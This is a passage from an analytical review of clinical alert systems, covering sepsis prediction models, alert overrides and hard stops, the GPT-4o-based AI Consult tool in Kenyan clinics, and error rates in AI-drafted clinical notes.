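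Version 2 does better at identifying sepsis before clinicians do. Wong and colleagues treated the first order for antibiotics, a blood lactate test or a culture as the moment when clinicians recognised sepsis. Using only scores from before that moment, they found an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90, slightly below the model's overall results. Correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians recognised sepsis, depending on the site. The advantage was less consistent at Mass General Brigham. Using only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC there from 0.89 to 0.75, though using only those from before cultures or antibiotics made no difference.

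Both studies identify sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated would therefore count as not having it, and an alert for that patient would count as false. Alerts could matter most for these patients, but this method cannot measure how many of them the model flags.

### The report that staff acknowledged 13% of alerts

Mirugwe writes that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and cites a 2024 paper by Edelson and colleagues that compared early warning scores. AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024) attributes the same figure to Jennifer Johnson, a nurse practitioner at Yale New Haven Health. She said the model had fired more than 140,000 times across the system in the first ten months of 2023, about 460 times a day.

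AgileMD, which Edelson co-founded, sells eCART, the early warning score that Yale adopted instead. The figure may be right, but it comes from a rival vendor's summary of a customer's talk. The recap doesn't define "acknowledged", and a nurse who saw the alert and went straight to the patient might not have clicked anything. It also doesn't give the model version. Of the four health systems in Wong's study, two switched to version 2 in the second half of 2023 and two in 2024, so Yale was probably still on version 1 for most of that period.

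The recap contrasts the 13% with eCART, where nurses completed a sepsis screen or recorded how worried they were for more than 90% of patients with raised scores. But the 13% is a share of alerts, not patients. As with the Singapore catheter alert, repeated alerts can make the response rate per alert low even if staff respond once for every patient. Yale's nurses may well have paid more attention to eCART, but comparing these two figures exaggerates the difference.

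The recap doesn't show which alerts nurses acknowledged at Yale, so the similarity between the 13% acknowledged there and the 12% that were correct in the Michigan test is not evidence that nurses were picking out the true alerts. There is better evidence that the volume of alerts wore nurses down. According to EHRIntelligence, the University of Michigan paused the Epic alerts in April 2020, a few weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses reported getting too many.

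### What TREWS asked of clinicians

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis model developed at Johns Hopkins University, had a much higher response rate. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports two years of data from five hospitals, where TREWS generated 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. Users of most such systems respond to 6% to 45% of alerts, unless the hospital assigns dedicated staff. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated.

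At the hospital where Henry and colleagues interviewed staff, TREWS waited to alert until a patient with a raised predicted risk also showed a sign of organ failure, such as an abnormal test result. Clinicians had asked for this because they wanted to check an alert against something they could see. A prediction can therefore come too early for clinicians to act on, as well as too late to add information. The delay presumably reduced the warning time, but a doctor who opened the chart would find a reason for the alert.

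Once the alert was active, staff worked through a three-part page in the patient's record. In the first part, the nurse completed an assessment. In the second, a provider (a clinician who can place orders) confirmed that the patient had sepsis, dismissed the alert, or paused it until more information was available. The third was for managing treatment, and providers could place orders there. Everyone could see all three parts, but each user could act only within their own role.

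The page also listed the measurements the model had used and starred the most important ones. Clinicians had little time to explore these explanations and did not regard understanding the calculation as a main reason for using the system. They relied more on having seen TREWS be right or wrong, and on colleagues' recommendations.

The pause option may matter more than it seems, because a doctor still waiting for a lactate result can't yet confirm or rule out sepsis. If the only choices are to accept or dismiss the alert, the doctor will probably dismiss it, and the log will record a considered decision to wait as an override. One physician said the hospital's previous rule-based sepsis alert "kept telling you to reorder lactate every time you'd open the patient's chart", even after the provider had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

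The page's design is only one possible reason for the high response rate. The clinicians interviewed also considered TREWS more reliable than the old alert, though the researchers lacked the records to compare the two directly. Clinicians could help set its sensitivity, and the deployment team attended staff meetings and answered questions. A recorded evaluation doesn't prove careful review, because a quick click on "dismiss" also counts as one. The 38% isn't directly comparable with the 12% for Epic's model. The Michigan researchers checked Epic's model against fixed criteria, whereas the clinicians who confirmed sepsis had just read an alert suggesting it, which may have influenced some of them.

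### What prompt confirmation can prove

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Adams and colleagues of 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Confirmation of the alert by a provider within three hours was associated with hospital mortality that was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), after adjustment for differences between the patients.

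This study didn't assign patients at random, although Mirugwe calls it a trial. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, but providers confirmed some alerts faster than others. The result is therefore about the speed of the response and can't show what would have happened without TREWS.

Providers may also confirm easier cases faster. Imagine 1,000 patients with obvious sepsis, 10% of whom die, and 1,000 with a confusing illness, 20% of whom die. Providers promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the confusing ones. Even if prompt confirmation has no effect, 13.3% of the promptly confirmed patients die, compared with 17.5% of the others. This 4.2-point difference is larger than the one Adams and colleagues found.

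Statistical adjustment can remove this bias only where the record captures how clear the diagnosis or how busy the ward was. Taj and colleagues rated the study at serious risk of bias for this reason. The bias could also go in the opposite direction, if providers confirmed alerts fastest for the patients who looked closest to death. Earlier treatment plausibly saved some patients, but we don't know how much of the 3.3 points came from it, or how much of the earlier treatment came from the alert.

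*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Korean study, has the same weakness. It followed 2,906 ward admissions that triggered an alert from a deep-learning model. Staff reassessed or treated 48.4% of the patients within 24 hours. In that group, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the rest. The hospital's rapid response team worked only on weekdays from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., so an alert at night may have coincided with slower care of every kind. The no-response group may also include patients whose hearts stopped before anyone had time to respond. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the model.

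### Who receives the alert

The main deployments sent their alerts to different people.

| Program | Recipient | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER | Bedside and emergency nurses | Period before launch | Hospital mortality 1.9 points lower |
| TREWS | Nurse and provider | Alerts not confirmed within three hours | Hospital mortality 3.3 points lower |
| Tarabichi and colleagues' trial | Emergency physician and pharmacist | Standard care, randomized | Antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0 |
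| Kaiser Permanente | Remote nurse, then rapid response team | Hospitals still without the program | 30-day mortality 16% lower in relative terms |
| Korean cardiac arrest model | Ward staff and rapid response team | Alerts with no response within 24 hours | Ward cardiac arrests 1.06% instead of 2.07% |

Bedside nurses can check an alert immediately by looking at the patient, but they usually can't prescribe antibiotics. Nurses who received an alert from COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model, were therefore asked to record a response and, where needed, notify the physician. According to Taj and colleagues, patients got antibiotics sooner only when the nurse answered that they would notify the physician immediately. This is consistent with the alert working by getting the physician involved, but nurses presumably chose that answer for the patients who looked sickest, who might have been treated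 sooner anyway.

COMPOSER also limited false alarms by giving no prediction when a patient's data differed too much from its training data. Its PPV was 20.1% and its sensitivity 80%. At 1.65 alerts per nurse per month, each nurse would see a correct one about every three months. So few alerts are not a burden, but they also give a nurse little chance to learn from experience whether the alerts are reliable.

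Physicians can act on an alert themselves, and sending alerts to them has the strongest randomized evidence, although most of it isn't about sepsis. Taj and colleagues describe a Taiwanese trial of 15,965 patients in which a model used electrocardiograms to estimate each patient's risk of death. Physicians of patients in the intervention group received a report and a warning message. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group had died, compared with 4.3% of the control group. The benefit was mainly among patients the model had classified as high risk, as expected if the warnings caused it.

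In the sepsis trial by Tarabichi and colleagues, emergency physicians got a flag that did not interrupt them, and a pharmacist got an automated message at the same time. Patients received antibiotics 0.7 hours sooner than under standard care and spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. This is good evidence for the combination in one emergency department, but the trial can't show whether the flag, the pharmacist or both made the difference.

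At 19 Kaiser Permanente hospitals, a deterioration model recalculated patients' risk scores every hour, and trained nurses working away from the wards did the first review of high scores. If they were concerned, they contacted the hospital's rapid response team, which goes to patients who are getting worse. The evaluation compared 15,487 hospitalizations that reached the alert threshold where the program was running with 28,462 that reached it at hospitals that hadn't started yet. Mortality within 30 days was 16% lower in relative terms with the program, or about three deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible patients.

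This comparison is fairer than the one for TREWS because it grouped patients by their hospital's start date rather than by how quickly a clinician responded. The hospitals that started first may still have been better run. The program also included extra nurses and a set procedure for responding, so a hospital that bought only the model could not expect the same result.

A dedicated reviewer can spare physicians many false alarms. Suppose a model produces 100 alerts and 12 are correct. A nurse reviews them all, dismisses 66 of the 88 false ones and mistakenly dismisses one true one. The physician then receives 11 true alerts and 22 false ones, so a third are correct instead of about one in eight. The nurse still spends time on the false alarms, but that time is set aside for reviewing alerts, and the physician is interrupted less often while prescribing for other patients. The drawbacks are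 that the physician isn't told about one true case and the hospital has to pay the nurse.

Duke's Sepsis Watch takes the same approach by having rapid response nurses monitor its dashboard. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (Singla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a validation at four community emergency departments that found good accuracy, with an AUROC between 0.906 and 0.960. AUROC measures how well the model predicts sepsis, so it can't show whether rapid response nurses notice more of the warnings than bedside staff would.

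Taj and colleagues conclude that benefit seems to depend as much on how hospitals route and act on alerts as on the model's accuracy. That is plausible, but none of the nine studies they reviewed sent the same alert to different recipients. The programs also differed in their models, patients and staffing, so the table above can't show which recipient is best.

### Asking for a specific action

A risk score on its own indicates that something may be wrong but not what to do next. The audit of 616 inbox messages in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* suggests that this omission makes it easier for clinicians to move on. The messages were sent in 2010 and 2011, before current AI, and warned primary care physicians in Massachusetts about the medications of older patients who had just left hospital.

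| Type of message | Messages | Physician went straight to the chart | Median time on the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | 445 | 28.1% | 17 seconds |
| Recommended a test | 140 | 47.1% | 42 seconds |
| Recommended a medication change | 31 | 54.8% | 51 seconds |

The last percentage is based on only 31 medication recommendations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 71%. The researchers also didn't assign the message types at random. A message that recommends stopping a drug may concern a more serious problem than one that lists a new prescription, and physicians may have been responding to the problem rather than the type of message. Even so, two physicians had reviewed every message for four months before the launch and removed those they thought nobody could act on. The information-only messages had passed that review, but physicians still usually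 moved on without opening the chart.

The recipient mattered here too. A colleague or staff member opened about a fifth of the original 799 messages. The intended physician's odds of looking at the medication list or ordering a medication by the end of the next day were about twice as high when that physician opened the message. How soon anyone opened the message made no clear difference. More chart viewing did not lead to better outcomes, since the original trial found the messages neither increased office visits nor reduced readmissions.

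### Interrupting the clinician or waiting to be noticed

The obvious test of whether a risk score should interrupt clinicians is to randomly assign them to a pop-up or a passive display, with the same model and threshold in both groups. None of the nine studies that Taj and colleagues found in a search up to May 2026 did this. Tarabichi and colleagues compared their non-interruptive flag with standard care. A Thai trial put a machine-learning alert on a screen that all emergency staff could see. In that group, 68.4% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% under a conventional rule-based alert. But the two groups also used different models, so the shared screen may have contributed nothing to the difference.

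The review includes no trial that showed the same AI score in two ways, but this is only weak evidence that nobody has run one. The review accepted only studies that compared an AI system with usual care, a conventional alert or an earlier period, so it would probably have excluded such a trial. Research on how staff use these tools is scarce in any case. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, found workflow or process measures in only 13 of 275 publications.

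The Tarabichi trial shows that a sepsis warning can speed up treatment without blocking anyone's screen, at least when a pharmacist also gets a message. A hospital whose alerts are wrong seven times out of eight therefore has reason to try a passive flag with a named second recipient before adding another pop-up.

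## Removing, ranking and redesigning alerts

A hospital that wants clinicians to read its alerts can switch some off, hide those it knows are wrong, show others without interrupting the clinician, or make the rest harder to ignore. Most of the evidence on these changes comes from rule-based software, and it covers the number of alerts and orders better than the effect on patients.

### Repairing and retiring faulty alerts

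A few alerts can account for a large share of overrides. Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, had about 1,500 different interruptive alerts in the first half of 2023. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, found that eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides, excluding drug allergy and interaction alerts. Staff overrode these eleven about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest.

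The team first ranked the alerts by number of overrides and plotted each one over time, looking for sudden changes in how often it appeared. They then broke the override counts down by hospital, department and job. An existing panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff discussed why the worst alerts existed and why people overrode them. When the panel did not recognise an alert, the team interviewed the people who maintained it and staff at the site with the most overrides.

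The alert with the most overrides reminded staff to verify the medications a patient took at home. It appeared 303,166 times in six months, and staff overrode it 99% of the time. Pharmacists and physicians share this task, and the alert appeared whenever a physician started before the pharmacist had finished. Another alert prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. A diagnosis such as depression on the patient's long-term problem list could trigger it, even if the patient had come in for something else.

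A hospital can fix faults like these, but it can't always remove the alert. Four of the eight alerts with consistently high overrides existed to meet regulatory requirements, and those four accounted for about 15% of all overrides.

An alert can also start to misfire without any change to its software. In April 2023, overrides at Mayo rose sharply for an alert about patients whose isolation precautions didn't match their infection. The technical team found no error in the alert's logic, but Mayo had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks for COVID-19, and the alert, originally built for infection control staff, was now interrupting nurses and physicians.

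Ranking alerts by overrides is a sensible way to find candidates for repair, but it will also pick out useful alerts that staff dismiss from habit, so someone still has to judge which ones need repair. The study was designed to find and diagnose faulty alerts, so it can't show whether patients did better after the repairs.

Hospitals can also be slow to retire alerts. In the Boston interviews, one member of an alert committee told Khan and Schnipper that opinion leaned towards the view that "over alerting is better than under alerting". Another described a fear that, without an interruptive alert, someone would miss a problem and a patient might be harmed or an inspector might cite the hospital. An information-systems employee admitted that the hospital had neglected to review alerts after launch. Comparing the alerts about contrast dye with an updated policy had taken months.

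Removing alerts saves relatively little time. Khan and Schnipper cite a large academic health system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or roughly five seconds each. Halving the number would save about 35 hours a month across the whole system. A stronger reason to remove alerts is that clinicians might read the remaining ones more carefully, but counting deleted alerts doesn't measure whether they do. In Baysari and colleagues' experiment, students who had seen fewer alerts spent longer on each one but didn't respond more accurately.

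### Suppressing known false positives

Some alerts are useful in general but wrong for a particular patient. One Boston clinician complained about allergy warnings for drugs the patient had taken six times during the last hospital stay. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) tried to identify such alerts automatically by comparing each drug that triggered an allergy alert with records of the drugs the patient had already received.

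Clinicians at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital overrode 98.9% of its 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023. Fewer than one in ten alerts involved the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest involved a related drug. In 70% of alerts, the patient had received the drug before, and in 52%, the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded.

Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital may be able to safely suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts. The lower figure is much easier to defend. Suppose a patient takes amoxicillin in March, develops hives, and a doctor records an allergy. If another doctor orders amoxicillin in June, the records will show an earlier dose, but that dose caused the allergy. The 18% of alerts between the two figures could include many cases like this.

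A dose given after the allergy was recorded doesn't prove that the patient tolerated the drug. The researchers checked whether patients had received the drug, not whether they had reacted to it. A safer rule would require a later dose and no sign of a reaction.

The rule could also hide alerts that clinicians heed. Of the 1,074 alerts that clinicians accepted that year, 718 were for drugs the patient had received before, so suppressing all such alerts would have hidden two-thirds of those accepted. Clinicians may have withheld a safe drug in some of these cases, but a hospital should check before assuming so.

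Masud and colleagues did not suppress any alerts, so the reduction is a projection and its effect on care is unknown. Clinicians also did not pay noticeably more attention when the patient had no record of receiving the drug, and overrode 98.8% of those alerts too.

### Filters that learn from past overrides

A hospital could also train a model to choose which alerts to hide, instead of writing a separate rule for every kind of false alarm. The developer collects past alerts, labels each one "accepted" or "overridden", and records details such as the drug, the patient's test results, the ward and the time of day. The model learns which details go with an override and estimates the probability that a clinician will override each new alert. The hospital then hides alerts whose probability is above a threshold, such as 90%.

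The labels record what clinicians did, which may not be what they should have done. If the training data include alerts that clinicians dismissed out of habit, the filter learns to hide alerts they should have read.

At the rates Cho and colleagues reported for kidney warnings, prescribers would override 782 of every 1,000 warnings, about 230 of them appropriately and 552 inappropriately. A filter that predicted overrides perfectly would hide all 782, including the 552 that prescribers were wrong to override.

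Testing the filter against the same kind of labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because every hidden alert would count as a correct prediction. At the Alabama hospital, a filter that hid every allergy alert would be 98.9% accurate. Retraining doesn't help much either, because clinicians can't respond to hidden alerts.

A hospital can reduce the problem by having pharmacists or physicians review the charts for a sample of alerts and label whether each alert deserved action. It can also keep showing a random share of the alerts that the filter would hide. Leaving very fast dismissals out of the training data takes less work, but it also removes some correct dismissals, because experienced clinicians sometimes recognise an irrelevant alert in a second or two.

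### Passive displays and severity levels

Some alerts are correct but can wait. Clinicians in the Boston interviews suggested replacing pop-ups with flags, saving alerts for the afternoon when they write notes, or grouping them so they could work through several at once. Large hospitals already avoid interrupting staff for most alerts. Of the 51 million alert events at Mayo's hospitals, 93% were passive or never appeared on a screen.

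Making an alert passive reduces interruptions, but clinicians may then miss it, as most did at first in the Blecker study. The change is therefore safest for alerts that can be missed with little harm, or that someone else is responsible for checking.

Ranking alerts by severity lets a hospital interrupt clinicians only for the most dangerous problems, but a severity label alone may achieve very little. In Alabama, clinicians overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others, and they could close both kinds in the same way. The difference was statistically significant because there were so many alerts, but it has almost no practical importance.

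A more useful ranking would change what the clinician has to do. For example, a severe alert could block the screen, a moderate one could appear as an icon, and a minor one could stay hidden. This helps only if the ranking is accurate, because a serious problem ranked low becomes easier to miss.

### Orders inside the alert and required reasons

Clinicians may also ignore an alert because acting on it takes too many steps. One clinician described confirming that a problem existed, then having to return to an earlier screen to fix it, and said alerts worked best "when they bring up the order for you". Mayo's expert panel similarly complained that the suicide assessment alert gave nurses no way to act within the alert window.

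The recipient should also be the right person to place the order. Another Boston clinician asked why physicians had to order antiseptic wipes for patients with a central line, a tube into a large vein, when nurses could do it. Moving that task to nurses would spare physicians an interruption and might get the wipes ordered sooner. These are clinicians' opinions, and the interviews did not measure whether either change improved care. A ready-made order also makes it easier to accept bad advice.

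Requiring clinicians to give a reason for each override may only add another click, though it is meant to make them stop and think. At the Alabama hospital, the most common reason was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", which clinicians gave for 42.8% of overrides. Physicians there told the researchers informally that they often expected a false alert and chose a meaningless reason, such as the default option.

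The override reasons clinicians record also depend on the menu's options. In 70% of the Alabama alerts, the patient had already received the drug, but the nine reasons that Masud and colleagues list don't include prior tolerance. Clinicians chose "Allergy information not correct" for 0.4% of overrides. At the Boston hospital in the Topaz study, prior tolerance accounted for about half of the stated reasons. A filter trained with these reasons as labels would partly learn how each hospital had designed its menu.

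### Blocking the order

A hard stop prevents the clinician from completing an order. The main evidence on its harms is a randomized trial by Strom and colleagues (2010), *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, which involved 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centers in Philadelphia. The trial tested a rule-based alert meant to stop clinicians from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can increase warfarin's effect and cause bleeding.

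Clinicians in the hard-stop group did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the trial ended early because four patients in the hard-stop group who needed treatment immediately got it late. Two needed the antibiotic and two needed warfarin.

The hard-stop group had 194 alerts, and about one in 48 led to a recognised delay. If clinicians in that group had responded as the control group did, they would have held back about 85 fewer orders, so there was one delay for about every 21 extra orders stopped. These estimates are rough because they are based on four patients. The trial also didn't show how many bleeds, if any, the block prevented.

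Prescribing this antibiotic with warfarin is dangerous but sometimes necessary. If a patient on warfarin has an infection that needs it, the doctor can prescribe both and monitor the patient's blood closely. A hard stop blocks these prescriptions as well as careless ones. Hard stops make more sense for orders that are almost never right, such as a tenfold overdose, than for combinations that are appropriate for some patients.

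### AI Consult: when it runs and what clinicians see

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, uses several of these remedies in one tool, AI Consult. The tool uses GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to look for mistakes in clinical officers' notes and decisions. These officers see most of Penda's patients and have three years of training plus a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed the tool and tested it at 15 clinics.

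In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The second version runs automatically when the clinician finishes typing in one of five fields and moves on: the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications. GPT-4o receives what the clinician has written so far, along with Penda's instructions and a summary of local guidelines. It returns a color, a reason and an action to consider.

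- Green means no concerns and appears as a check mark.
- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell that the clinician can choose to open.
- Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing.

Clinicians can acknowledge a red alert and leave the decision unchanged, so it forces them to look but does not block the order.

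Penda had difficulty timing the alerts. It first ran the model when clinicians sent patients to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then they had often told the patients what would happen next and found it awkward to change course. In another early version, acknowledging one red alert rechecked the field the clinician was still typing in, which could open another red alert. Penda also added the green check mark because clinicians were waiting to see whether a warning would appear.

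The team set the alert thresholds by giving the model examples of red, yellow and green cases. Missing vital signs always called for a red alert. Missing details of the patient's history initially triggered too many red alerts, so the team relaxed that standard. Korom and colleagues say the requests for more history weren't unreasonable, but meeting them would have required too large a change in how clinicians wrote notes.

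Independent physicians rated visits for errors without knowing whether the clinician had used AI Consult. Their ratings mostly matched the last color that the tool gave, or would have given had it been visible.

| Category | Error rate when left red | When left yellow | When left green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
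| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The color ranking worked for history, diagnosis and treatment, but it did not show whether clinicians had ordered the right tests. A green check mark was weak reassurance, since the physicians found an error in a third of treatment plans that ended green. They also found an error in more than half of the plans that ended yellow, and clinicians could leave those warnings unopened.

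### How the response to red alerts changed

Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each clinic access to AI Consult from January 30 to April 18, 2025. For the other clinicians, the tool ran silently. Penda could therefore compare how often visits in each group ended with an unresolved red alert, which it called the "left in red" rate.

At first, the tool hardly changed this rate, which was 35% to 40% in both groups. The rate later fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who could not. The red alerts were mandatory in principle from the start, so requiring clinicians to acknowledge a warning was evidently not enough to lower the rate.

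During the first month, Penda fixed slow responses, adjusted the model's instructions and made the alerts more reliable. From March, it added coaching. Experienced users at each clinic helped their colleagues, and managers told clinicians their left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their peers'. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, and Penda asked them to write during the visit so that the alert would arrive in time.

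Because the coaching started just after the technical repairs, the study can't separate their effects. Clinicians could also lower their score by writing a more complete note without treating the patient any differently. The share of visits with a red first response in any category also fell, from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% without the tool. Clinicians may have learned to avoid common mistakes, or at least to record what the model checked. The least responsive clinicians improved at first and then worsened.

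### Errors and patient outcomes

The physicians reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits. From March onward, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That meant one fewer visit with a treatment error for every 13.9 visits, which implies that the share of visits with such errors fell from roughly 57% to 49%. During the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been due to chance.

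The randomization and blinded ratings make this fairly strong evidence, but the reviewers could see only the notes. A clinician who examined a child properly and wrote nothing down would look worse than one the tool had prompted to record the exam. Notes were longer with AI Consult, and history-taking errors fell the most, by 32%. Better documentation could explain part of the improvement, though it less convincingly explains the drop in wrong medications.

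Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those whose clinicians did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. The tool may also have slowed clinicians down, as the median visit took 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 minutes without it.

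OpenAI funded this study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI.

In a later, more independent trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial's design, analysis or reporting. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

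The trial, published in June 2026, found no significant difference in treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment failure included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care and harmful errors. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the difference because the clinics contributed very unequal numbers of patients to the two groups. For example, one clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group.

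Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, a large effect for a tool that had reduced treatment errors by 13%, so a smaller benefit remains possible. Some control clinicians may also have already learned from AI Consult, because the trial began four days after the earlier study ended and assigned clinicians to groups again.

Some benefits would not appear within two weeks. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed it. The referral could benefit the child for years without changing how the child felt on day 14.

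Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes. The odds of a better rating from reviewers were 1.74 times as high for their diagnoses and 1.71 times as high for their treatment plans. Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the longer visits in the earlier study may be avoidable.

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's decision about the advice justified in only 28.4% of cases. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to follow the advice, which may be one reason clinicians ignored so much good advice.

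If clinicians followed more of the advice, they might also follow more harmful advice. Penda's audit of 100 cases from the first version found no harmful advice, but a larger study, *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* (2026), found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. The gap is too large to be chance, so the reviewers probably used different standards or examined different versions of the tool. In the larger study, clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of encounters, yet 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations appeared in the final notes. Some of these may have matched what the clinician already planned, so clinicians did not necessarily copy all 67 from the tool. Still, a falling left-in-red rate is an improvement only if the red alerts are correct.

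## How clinicians check AI-drafted notes

A clinician who overlooks a mistake in an AI-drafted note signs it into the patient's record, a different risk from missing advice by ignoring a correct alert. Ambient scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the note, have made checking for such mistakes routine in many clinics. Research on these scribes is newer than most research on alerts and concerns language models rather than fixed rules.

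### From the recording to the signature

*For the record*, a review of AI scribes (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), describes how they work. A microphone picks up the conversation, and speech recognition turns it into a transcript labelled by speaker. A large language model selects the parts that belong in a clinical note and arranges them under headings, sometimes with access to the patient's existing record. The clinician then reviews and approves the draft.

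At the University of California, Irvine, the AI scribe can draft four sections: the history of present illness (the patient's account of the problem), the physical exam, the results, and the assessment and plan. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* that clinicians choose which of these to insert into the note in Epic, edit the text and then sign. Some use only the sections they trust.

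Mistakes can enter at either automated step. In one test that O´Kane and colleagues describe, speech recognition changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Systems also mistranscribed or dropped short replies such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which can be a patient's only answer to a question. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language scribe that transcribed the stomach drug pantoprazole as "plantenzorg", or plant care. Clinicians would probably notice that error before signing, but the facemask error is easier to miss because ten minutes looks as plausible as 16 hours.

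The language model can also draw a wrong conclusion from correctly transcribed words. A physician interviewed for TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* had a patient who said she could try eating more meat for protein, and the AI scribe recorded her as a vegetarian.

### What physicians changed at UC Davis

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at UC Davis Health in California volunteered to test an ambient scribe and used it for 7,545 notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports how much of the drafts the physicians changed and how many errors they noticed.

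The vendor could supply edit data for only 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

The vendor calculates these percentages by dividing the number of edited words by the length of the final note. If a physician deletes 100 words from a 200-word draft, the note counts as 100% edited, while adding 100 words to the same draft counts as 33%. Physicians who prefer short notes will therefore look like heavier editors than those who prefer long ones.

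The physicians also rated 356 of their own drafts for errors. They reported no problem in 242 of them (68%), so physicians may have read some notes and left them unedited because they found nothing to fix. The share of notes they left unedited was much smaller than 68%, which suggests that they edited many sound drafts for other reasons.

A high edit rate may have little to do with errors, and the ear, nose and throat surgeons are the clearest example. They reported no problems in any of the 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes with edit data. Only three of these surgeons took part.

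Omissions were the most common problem, appearing in 18% of the rated drafts. Hallucinations, meaning statements the AI had invented, appeared in 11.5%, and 9.3% misreported something from the conversation or attributed it to the wrong person. Physicians rated most errors as mild or moderate, but 19 drafts (5.3%) had at least one that could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it. One such draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan. Another left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed.

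### How many errors would get through

The number of notes that a physician signs with a serious error still in them depends on three things:

expected missed errors = notes × error rate × (1 − share caught)

At the UC Davis rate, a physician who signs 20 notes a day would see about one draft with a serious error each day (20 × 0.053). The pilot did not measure what share of these errors physicians catch, so the shares below are assumptions.

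| Share of serious errors caught | Notes signed with a serious error, per day | About one every |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.53 | 2 working days |
| 80% | 0.21 | 5 working days |
| 90% | 0.11 | 9 working days |
| 95% | 0.05 | 19 working days |

O'Kane and colleagues cite a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a drop of 88%. This could help narrow the range, and would put our physician near the 90% row. But physicians may catch fewer of a language model's mistakes, because these usually come in fluent sentences, whereas a speech recognition error often produces a word that makes no sense.

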